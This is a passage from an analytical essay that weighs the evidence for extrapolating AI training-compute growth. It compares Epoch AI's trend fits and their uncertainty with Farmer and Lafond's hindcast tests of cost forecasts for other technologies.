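The two methods sometimes disagree, so a forecaster also needs a rule for choosing between them. In its later comparison of Chinese models with the rest of the world, Epoch AI chose the curve with the lowest BIC unless the scores were within 2 points. It then compared cross-validation errors, and if those were within 5%, it chose the curve with the fewest adjustable quantities. For models developed outside China, this rule gave a straight line with growth of 4.8 times a year. Using BIC alone gave a break in December 2019 and growth of 4.3 times a year afterwards. Epoch also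 required each segment to contain at least ten models, a minimum it calls somewhat arbitrary. Lowering the minimum to five while keeping the full rule gave a break in late 2019 and growth of 4.4 times a year.

### The 2024 comparison

The table shows the yearly growth that Epoch AI found with each kind of line, using data up to May 2024. For the broken lines, it shows the growth after the break.

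| Models | Straight | Kinked | With a jump | Best BIC | Best cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable, from 2010 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Straight | Hyperbolic, barely |
| Running top 10, with the two AlphaGo systems | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 | Jump | Jump |
| Running top 10, without them | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 | Kinked, by 1.7 points | Kinked |
| Notable language models, from June 2017 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 71 | Straight | Straight |
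| Top 10 language models, from June 2017 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Jump, by 0.6 points | Kinked |
| Google DeepMind's top models | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 | Jump | Straight |

The figure of 71 shows how a flexible curve can go wrong. The curve breaks in November 2022, so the slope after the break is fitted to a year and a half of very scattered models, and the interval around the figure runs from 3.9 to 9,773.

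A straight line is a reasonable choice for all notable models, but the kinked line had a better BIC in 42% of the bootstrap samples, and Epoch said it could not rule out an acceleration.

At the frontier, by contrast, growth in the running top 10 slowed around 2018, and the broken lines outperformed the straight one in every bootstrap sample. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kinked line breaks between October 2016 and August 2019, and growth afterwards is 4.2 times a year, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch says it isn't confident in this explanation.

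The two AlphaGo systems came out just before the break and raise the fitted line there, so growth looks faster before the break and slower after it. Including them lowers the later growth rate in the kinked fit from 4.2x to 3.3x per year, with an interval of 2.8x to 4.1x. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute was used to simulate games to generate data, which is unusual in modern machine learning.

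Epoch's main text describes the curve with growth of 3.3 times a year as the best fit when the AlphaGo systems are included. But in its appendix, the line with a jump scores better on both BIC and cross-validation, and it gives 4.35 times a year. The best-scoring curve without the two systems gives 4.2, so including them changes the estimate greatly only if the forecaster assumes no jump.

The outliers may not be real. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. In its newer table of notable models, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less, and doesn't explain the change. With the new figure, AlphaGo Zero used less compute than AlphaGo Lee, from early 2016, and wouldn't be an outlier. If the new figure is right, much of the argument over whether to exclude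 AlphaGo Zero was about a measurement error.

The estimated growth rate for the largest models depends heavily on how they are identified. The 2022 paper identified them by their distance above the average, and Epoch AI switched to the running top 10 in 2024. On the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one 5.3. Epoch prefers the running top 10 because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. To check robustness, it varied the cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. This is good evidence that the exact cut-off makes little difference, but it doesn't test the choice of a running top group over the old definition.

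Language models need a separate trend because they started with much less training compute than the largest models of other kinds. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Growth for the largest language models slowed in about mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3, once they had caught up with the largest models of any kind. Their compute then grew about 5-fold a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Extrapolating the 9.5-fold rate would assume that the catch-up growth continues indefinitely.

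Epoch recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary, partly because so many different samples gave similar rates. The training compute of OpenAI's largest models grew 5.3 times a year, that of Google DeepMind's 4.9 and that of Meta's 7.1. This agreement shows that the figure doesn't depend on one way of selecting models, but the samples overlap heavily. GPT-4, for instance, is a notable model, a frontier model, a top language model and a top OpenAI model, so an error in its compute estimate would shift the slopes of all four samples in the same direction.

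### The current rate and the models behind it

The current growth rate for frontier language models, 5x per year since 2020, comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026. The dashboard doesn't list the models behind this rate, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes a filter that probably matches the one used. It selects notable models that handle language and were among the top 5 by training compute at release.

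Applying that filter to Epoch AI's table of notable models, which ends in September 2025, leaves 42 models released since the start of 2020. A straight line fitted to them rises by a factor of 4.8 a year, so the list is probably close to the one behind the dashboard. It begins with Google's Meena and ends with Grok 4. Nine of the models are from 2024, and Epoch AI inferred the compute for five of those from test scores.

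Only four of the models are from 2025, namely Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Without the two Grok models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would move into the top 5 and the fitted rate would fall to about 4.4 times a year. The trend therefore doesn't depend on xAI alone, though xAI's runs make it steeper. The GPT-4.5 estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch lists it at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in this table and 6.4 × 10²⁵ in an older one. Using the older figure lowers the rate only slightly, to about 4.7.

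The dashboard's trend also ends earlier than the dashboard's date. Epoch AI says that compute has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5 times a year, that takes ln 10,000 / ln 5 ≈ 5.7 years, so the trend ends around late 2025 or early 2026. Growth at that rate until November 2026 would have multiplied compute by about 60,000. The rate of 5 times a year therefore describes the years up to roughly Grok 4, and applying it to 2026 is already an extrapolation.

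### What the choice does to 2030

The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and extends several of these rates for five and a half years. The last column uses the first section's illustrative requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP.

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | Reaches 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Notable models since February 2022, low end | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2044 |
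| 3.3 | Top 10 with AlphaGo, kinked line | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | Top 10 without AlphaGo, kinked line | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Autumn 2030 |
| 5.0 | Language models since 2020 | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | Spring 2030 |
| 5.3 | Top 10, straight line | 4.8 × 10³⁰ | Early 2030 |
| 11.8 | Notable models since February 2022, high end | 4 × 10³² | Summer 2028 |

Extrapolations using growth rates of 3.3 and 5.3 times a year end about 13-fold apart, although both rates come from the same models and differ only in whether the fitted line is allowed to bend. This gap corresponds to a difference of less than two years in the forecast date. That may change whether a threshold is forecast for this decade or the next, but it hardly matters if the estimated compute requirement is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

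The forecasts in the first and last rows, which rely only on recent data, end more than 80,000-fold apart. Adding older data greatly narrows the range, but only if we assume that the process that produced AlexNet still determines the budgets of companies building data centres today.

### Why the intervals are too narrow

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for its current growth rate. Standard formulas and ordinary bootstraps for such intervals assume that the models' distances from the fitted line are independent. Models in a running top 5 or top 10 aren't independent, because whether a model gets in depends on the models before it, and one very large training run raises the threshold for later models. Rival companies also buy the same generation of chips at the same time and watch each other's spending.

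Some of the dependence between models comes from duplication. The 42 language models include Google's PaLM and three models that Google made by training PaLM further (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM), with compute figures between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nearly all the compute in each figure comes from the same training run, but a bootstrap that draws models one by one treats the four models as independent observations. Entering every model in the list twice would shrink the interval by about 30% without adding any information.

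The true range can be much wider if successive models tend to deviate from the trend line in the same direction. For example, if their deviations have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the trend grows by a factor of about √(1.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.7, and an interval of 4 to 6 becomes about 3.5 to 7. Statisticians can allow for this by resampling whole stretches of time instead of single models, but a series of less than six years contains few stretches to resample.

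The odds from BIC rest on the same assumption. For the running top 10 without AlphaGo, the kinked line beats the straight one by 20.9 BIC points, which at face value means odds of about 35,000 to 1. But the kink barely improves predictions for individual models. In cross-validation, it reduces the typical error only from 5.3-fold to 5.2-fold. The slowdown may well be real, but those odds overstate the evidence for it.

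An interval also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For the same top 10, the straight line gives growth of 4.9 to 5.7 times a year and the kinked line gives 3.6 to 4.9, so the two ranges barely touch. Epoch AI's bootstrap re-estimates the break date in each sample, so it accounts for uncertainty about when growth changed, but not about whether to allow a jump, which models to exclude or how to define the frontier. Those choices change the estimated rate by more than the width of the intervals.

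Cross-validation with random folds doesn't reliably show which curve will forecast best, even though it scores each curve on AI models left out of the fit. When a model from 2019 is left out, the fit still includes plenty of models from 2018 and 2020, so the curve only has to fill the gap between them. A forecast has to extend past the latest data, where curves that agree closely in the middle of the data can diverge quickly.

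For the top 10 language models, the straight line typically missed a left-out model by a factor of 5.2 and the kinked line by a factor of 4.4. Despite these similar errors, their forecasts end up about 40-fold apart after five and a half years, because the straight line grows 10-fold a year and the kinked line 5-fold. For notable models, the hyperbolic curve had the lowest cross-validation error by a very small margin, but it reaches infinite training compute on a particular date if extended far enough.

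A fairer test would score all the rival curves on a series of hindcasts, each from a later starting date. Epoch AI's check of its growth rates against GPT-4 was a step toward this, but it covered only one period and didn't compare the curves.

Even a sound method for finding breaks detects them late. If each segment must contain at least ten models, the last possible break in the list of 42 language models is in May 2024, with GPT-4o. If growth had halved or doubled in early 2025, the fitted line could not yet have a new segment reflecting the change. With about four new entries a year, as in 2025, such a change would take more than two years to become detectable.

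## How trend extrapolation was tested on other technologies

Researchers have run that fairer test on the prices of dozens of other technologies, using hindcasts from many starting dates. Their work shows how well exponential trends predict prices and gives a formula for the size of the error a forecaster should expect.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In this research, Moore's law means something broader than the doubling of transistors on a chip. It is the hypothesis that the cost of one unit of a technology, after inflation, falls by the same percentage every year:

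$$p(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting cost and *r* is the rate of decline, which differs between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell about 10% a year. In the same data, transistors got cheaper by about 39% a year and American milk by about 2%. Some things don't follow the law at all. Coal cost about as much when they wrote as it had in 1890, and electricity from American nuclear plants had become two or three times more expensive.

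Theodore Wright proposed a different law in 1936, based on the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production *x*, the number of units ever made, doubles:

$$p(x) = B\,x^{-w}$$

Here *B* is a constant and *w* sets how fast cost falls. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If that is right, a government can make solar power cheaper by buying more panels. Under Moore's law, taken literally, the price depends only on the date.

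Price records rarely reveal which law is right, for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production also grows exponentially, as *x* = *x*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>. Solving this for *t* and putting the result into Moore's law gives

$$p = p_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-r/g}$$

which is Wright's law with *w* = *r*/*g*. Solar production was doubling roughly every three years around 2010, so *g* was about 0.23. With *r* at 0.10, *w* is 0.43, and each doubling of production cuts the price by 26%. "Ten percent a year" and "26% per doubling" then describe the same price history. The laws come apart only if production changes pace. If it began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict a price fall of 14% a year, and Moore's law would still predict 10%.

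### Six formulas, 62 technologies

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes a common criticism of such curves, that nobody had rigorously compared how well the rival formulas predict. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made that comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of unbroken annual data on prices and production. They fitted the formulas by least squares and ran hindcasts from every possible starting date.

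| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

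The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team left it out of the final ranking. The other five formulas performed similarly, and the advantage of Wright's law over Moore's law at long horizons had borderline statistical significance. A real forecaster might not get even that advantage, because Wright's law predicts cost from production, which the forecaster would have to predict first.

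In almost every case, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, as Sahal's argument requires, so the data couldn't distinguish between the two laws. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later worked out forecast ranges for Wright's law too, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still calls the best forecasting method an open question.

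Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement in many industries, although Bill Gates once called it rare and said that computing had spoiled people into expecting it. The improvement was usually much slower than in computing.

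Errors also grew with the forecast horizon. The square root of the typical error, measured in logarithms, rose linearly by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. Using data up to 2009, the team forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected the 2020 forecast to be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the 2030 forecast by a factor of about five.

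### A formula for the forecast error

Nagy and colleagues used the same kind of regression as the log-linear fits to AI compute, which treats each point's distance from the line as a separate accident. Farmer and Lafond replaced it with a random walk with drift. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is the natural logarithm of cost in year *t*, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*<sub>t</sub> is a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. To see the difference, imagine a technology whose price is currently well above its trend line. The regression predicts that the price will return to the line. In the random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price and only the slope comes from the past. Farmer and Lafond found that this was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

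The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The intermediate prices cancel out of that average, which leaves only the first and the last:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The forecast for *τ* years ahead is *y*<sub>t</sub> + *μ̂τ*. The true value will be *y*<sub>t</sub> + *μτ* plus the *τ* shocks that arrive in the meantime, so the forecast error is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

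If the shocks are independent, an average of *m* of them has variance *σ*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *σ*²*τ*²/*m*. The *τ* future shocks add *σ*²*τ*. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The *τ* term in the bracket comes from random changes after the forecast date, and it remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from estimating the drift from a short record. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon *τ* is as long as the record *m*, and the second is larger at longer horizons.

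The table shows one standard deviation as a multiple of the forecast price, using *σ* = 0.15, the value for solar modules. A multiple of 2 means the price could easily be double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical miss, 5 past changes | Share of variance from drift error | Typical miss, 33 past changes | Share of variance from drift error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 times | 17% | 1.16 times | 3% |
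| 5 | 1.6 times | 50% | 1.4 times | 13% |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 67% | 1.7 times | 23% |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 80% | 2.3 times | 38% |

This assumes that the forecaster knows *σ*. In practice the forecaster has to estimate *σ* from the same few years of data, which raises the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *σ*², by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With *m* = 5 past changes, this error doubles, and with *m* = 33 it rises by 7%. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, in which large misses are more likely than in a normal distribution.

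If the model is right, dividing every error by the estimated *σ* and by √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) should make the errors for all technologies and horizons follow the same distribution. A single test can then include both a two-year forecast for transistors and a fifteen-year forecast for milk. This pooling makes the method testable, since most price records are too short to test it individually.

### What the hindcasts found

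Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. They estimated drift and volatility from five yearly changes, then forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this with the starting date moved forward a year at a time, which produced 6,391 forecasts. Because many of these forecasts overlap and so are far from independent, Farmer and Lafond simulated artificial price records from their model thousands of times and checked whether the real errors resembled the simulated ones.

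The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where *v*<sub>t</sub> is the new surprise in year *t* and *θ* is the part that carries over. If *σ* still stands for the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the error variance becomes

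$$\text{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[A\left((1+\theta)^2 - \frac{2\theta}{m}\right) - 2\theta\right]$$

where *A* stands for *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, the bracket in the simpler formula. Setting *θ* to zero gives that formula back. The value that best matched the hindcasts was 0.63. With a long record and a long horizon, it multiplies the variance by about 1.9 and makes the forecast range, on a log scale, about 38% wider.

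With *θ* at 0.63, the pooled errors fit the predicted t distribution well. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched those errors, so the width of their ranges was never tested fully out of sample. Averaging the values estimated for each technology separately gave 0.25, which the statistical test rejected. They argue that a single number fitted to more than 6,000 forecasts should be fairly reliable, and that no value was guaranteed to match 20 horizons at once. Both points are reasonable, but overlapping forecasts contain much less information than the same number of independent ones would.

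Forecasts also improved with longer price records. As the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, errors shrank about as much as they should if the drift were constant, which suggests that older prices were still useful for forecasting. Several of the records contain clear breaks in trend, and the measured errors include the effect of those breaks. In this sample, trends didn't break often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless.

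### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the formula for correlated noise to solar modules from 2013, with a drift of −0.10, *σ* = 0.15 and 33 past changes. For 2030 the horizon is 17 years, so *A* is 25.8 and the term in square brackets is 66.2. Dividing that term by 1 + 0.63² and multiplying by 0.15² gives a variance of 1.07, or a standard deviation of 1.03.

The central forecast for 2030 is $0.82 × e<sup>−1.7</sup>, or about $0.15 a watt. Two standard deviations either way is a factor of 7.9, so the 95% prediction interval is $0.02 to $1.18. The 2013 price is 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast, so the chance that modules cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 5%, compared with 1.3% under the uncorrelated formula.

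The same calculation can estimate the probability that solar will be cheaper than a rival by a given date. Suppose a rival source of energy cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its price never changes. The solar trend reaches that price after ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11 years, in 2024. The formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 72% in 2030. Six years after the trend reaches the rival's price, solar still has a 28% chance of being more expensive, even though the forecaster has 33 years of data and knows the target price exactly.

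Solar modules have kept getting cheaper since the forecast. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* describes the decline in their cost as roughly exponential, which is what Farmer and Lafond considered likely. This only weakly supports their error ranges, because they put the odds of a lower price in 2030 at 19 to 1, and a forecaster with much wider ranges would also have expected a lower price. The pooled hindcasts test the ranges better because they cover many technologies.

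### Trends and experts

Expert forecasts, the usual alternative to extrapolation, have a mixed record. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002) reviewed the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and his panel of technologists and futurists rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching for products that are already improving rapidly.

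Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Carie Mullins, a member of the team, had written a related study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. That study found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing more accurately than expert opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

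Some of that advantage may come from the technologies studied rather than the method. People extrapolate trends where a long, regular record exists, and such technologies may be easier to forecast by any means. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than the rest, and Albright found the same for computing. Fye and colleagues could not tell why from their data, so an AI forecaster who relies on this pattern does so without knowing its cause. Events arrived later than predicted about as often as earlier, so the forecasts had no consistent bias that a reader could correct for. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and expert judgement side by side.

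### Which technologies were in the sample

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at an earlier date could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled could fail their test, and its bad forecasts would then disappear from the results.

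Farmer and Lafond's sample contains only technologies that improved over their whole record, which they say were the ones they wanted to study. This selection may not distort the error formula much, because a random walk can have a drift of zero as easily as a negative one. But it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the study as proof that improving technologies keep improving.

An earlier, less obvious filter excluded short-lived products. Most of the records come from a database that Nagy and others compiled from whatever they could find, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of price and production data. A product that its makers abandoned after four years would not have had enough data to be included.

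The sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only four of the technologies are electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Half of the records cover 15 years or less.

Only nine of the technologies have the 26 years of prices needed to test a 20-year hindcast based on six years of data. The lengths of those records imply 121 hindcasts at the full 20 years, 54 of them for the price of American milk, which has by far the longest series at 79 years. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight left the pattern of errors much the same. They also extended the test to 73 years and found little change, but milk is the only technology with hindcasts beyond 34 years.

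There is some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted at horizons above 11 years. If this is not an accident of the few long records, plain extrapolation is somewhat too optimistic over the periods where long-range forecasters need it most. However, Nagy and colleagues point to evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans, which would make the same method too cautious for computers.

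Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that *σ* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A technology that improves at a rate of 0.10 a year would have a *σ* of about 0.10, and one that improves at 0.50 a year would have about 0.40. At the same horizon and with the same length of record, the faster technology's forecast range is about four times as wide on a log scale.

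However, Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate. The records count a 1970s television and a later one as one unit each, even though the later one is much better.

Few of these results are independent of one another. J. Doyne Farmer co-authored all three hindcasting papers, which use overlapping data. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of such work at a single institute, the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. The findings may well be right, but the same result from another group with newly collected data would be stronger confirmation than agreement among these papers.

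### Prices and quantities

The hindcasts all forecast unit costs, but training compute is a quantity, like production. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to deviate systematically from exponential growth.

One test extrapolated the growth of solar energy, whose output rose 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, when it supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy. If that growth continued while total consumption rose 2.6% a year, solar's share would reach 20% in 13.7 years, in 2027. The forecast had no error range and was presented only as an extrapolation, with the caveat that the same exercise for nuclear power would have looked far more optimistic in 1980 than in 2015. Wind power's growth rate changed sharply around 1988.

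Demand for any technology is limited, so production must eventually slow, and forecasters of quantity often use an S-shaped curve. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) present a forecasting method for technologies that follow such a curve and say they have validated it. Their 90% prediction interval for solar output in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). The upper bound is 16 times the lower, even though solar has decades of production data. The median forecast is 85 petawatt-hours a year, about as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources.

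The method applies only if the technology follows an S-curve, which a forecaster has to assume in the early years. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are regularities in past data and do not explain what causes growth, so careless use can make a contested and uncertain process look inevitable. Doubting the trend can also lead to errors. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting carbon emissions. In 2014 the International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario projected that solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, a figure the agency had only recently raised from 11%.

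## Judging whether that record carries over to AI compute

Sarma and colleagues support trend extrapolation with its record in neighbouring fields, but their only example is Moore's law, and they cite no test alongside it. They don't use Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the best available test of extrapolation, to support this claim, though they cite them in a passage on what would happen if AI progress stalled. In that case, they expect research on technology costs to become more relevant than forecasting methods made for AI.

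Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extending exponential trends predicted the costs of many technologies, with errors of a known size.
2. The training compute of AI models has followed an exponential trend.
3. Therefore extending that trend will predict training compute, with errors of a similar size.

The conclusion follows only if AI compute resembles the earlier cases in relevant ways. It should be the same kind of quantity, driven by a similar process. The forecast should look about as far ahead, from about as much data. Whoever picked the earlier cases should not have picked them because their extrapolations worked.

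Farmer and Lafond make a related assumption, which they call their key assumption. They treat every technology as following the same random process, but with its own rate of improvement and its own volatility. Pooling 53 technologies let them test this for unit costs. They left out other measures for the practical reason that they had cost data and could compare costs across technologies.

### What compute growth is made of

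Training compute is a total, not a unit cost, and it can grow if chips get faster, a developer uses more of them, or the run lasts longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these factors, using models released since 2018 that were in the top 10 by training compute. The intervals for these trends run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples.

| Factor | Growth a year | Interval | Share of growth (rounded) |
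|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip (FLOP/s) | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

The shares use logarithms because growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. For chip speed the share is

$$\frac{\ln 1.41}{\ln 1.41 + \ln 1.69 + \ln 1.53} = \frac{0.344}{1.294} \approx 27\%$$

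The three factors multiply to 3.65 rather than the direct fit's 4.17 because different models lack data for different factors. Chip speed accounts for 24% of the growth in the direct fit, or about a quarter.

Only the growth in chip speed closely resembles Moore's law. Chips get 1.41 times faster each year, which means their speed doubles every two years. Over five years, they become 5.6 times faster, while training compute at the fitted rate grows about 1,260 times. The remaining factor of about 225 comes from developers buying or renting more chips and running them for longer. Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that compute trends "follow from hardware economics". That describes the growth from chip speed well, but this is only about a quarter of the total on a log scale, and it describes the rest poorly.

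The split depends on the sample. Among top 5 models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. If the analysis starts in 2017, chip speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, which would raise its share to about a third if the other two rates stayed the same. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the split. Only 22 models had estimates, which suggested that utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year and accounted for 7% of the total growth.

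Even the chip-speed part doesn't fully match the price record, because a chip can be faster just by being larger and more expensive, in which case the cost of a FLOP may barely fall. The data points also differ. Many of the yearly figures in the price record are averages over a year of sales, which smooths out the decisions of single buyers, whereas the largest training run of a year is one project at one company.

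Compute has an advantage over many of those prices because a FLOP is a much more stable unit than a television, apart from the switch to shorter number formats.

### Learning and spending

Someone defending the comparison could reply that the process behind a trend doesn't matter. Farmer and Lafond's sample includes milk, memory chips and polystyrene, whose costs surely fell for different reasons. They acknowledge that every technology has its own story, but found they could forecast costs without knowing it. On this view, a method that works for both milk and memory chips might also work for compute.

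This is a good argument, but the sample covers only unit costs. Manufacturers of all these products gain by making them more cheaply, and once they find a way to do so, they usually keep using it. It is therefore plausible that a wide range of unit costs would follow similar trends. The same reasoning doesn't apply to budgets, which a company can cut in a single meeting.

Moore's law may not be a purely technical trend either. Sarma and colleagues recount how it began as an observation and became a shared plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. AI developers face a similar pressure. Sarma and colleagues suggest that firms may be spending on AI because falling behind a competitor would be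 catastrophic, whether or not they expect transformative AI soon. To that extent, the two trends are alike, and expecting AI compute to grow could help make it grow.

Chip improvements and larger training runs are funded differently. When chips get cheaper, customers can buy more of them, and the extra sales help pay for the next improvement. Each larger training run costs more than the last, and a shared plan can keep engineers working toward the same target but can't supply the money. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, training compute has grown by a factor of 4.17 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. At those rates, the cost of the largest run rises by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

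### How far ahead, and from how much data

Measured in years, a 2030 compute forecast based on about six years of data is well within the range of the hindcasts, which extended up to 20 years ahead from only five yearly changes.

Measured by the amount of change, it is near the edge of that range. Fivefold growth a year for five years multiplies compute by 3,125. Solar module prices fell by a factor of about 2,330 over the 57 years to 2013. At their average rates of improvement, only three of the 53 technologies (transistors, memory chips and hard disks) changed by a factor of 3,125 within their longest hindcasts.

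Compute also grows faster than any technology in the sample improved. It grows by a factor of 4.17 a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.43. The fastest improvement in the sample was in DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.84. DNA sequencing was also the least steady of the 53 technologies, with a yearly volatility of 0.83, more than five times that of solar modules.

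### Who picked the cases

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, which makes it poor evidence that trends generally last. A sceptic could just as easily cite American nuclear power, whose cost rose at a rate of 0.13 a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, and add that a large training run, as a single very expensive project, resembles a reactor more than a transistor. Neither example tests whether trends generally last, because each is chosen for its outcome.

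Adding more examples from computing also helps less than it seems to. Farmer and Lafond point out that hard disks also improved exponentially and depend on different physics from transistors, which makes them a separate piece of evidence. But they add that the two are tightly coupled, because computers need both. A customer who wants a faster computer also wants more storage, so a boom in one industry raises demand in the other.

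Pooled hindcasts are much better evidence than a famous example, even though Farmer and Lafond's sample left out the technologies that didn't improve. But AI compute may itself be a selected case, since forecasters chose to extrapolate it partly because it had grown so steadily.

### The error formula applied to compute

Suppose, despite all this, that training compute does follow a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives the standard error of a forecast. Take a yearly scatter (*σ*) of 0.3 orders of magnitude, which means that growth in a typical year differs from the average by a factor of two. With six past changes and a horizon of five years,

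$$0.3 \times \sqrt{5 + \frac{5^2}{6}} \approx 0.91$$

That is 0.91 orders of magnitude, so a typical miss is a factor of about eight.

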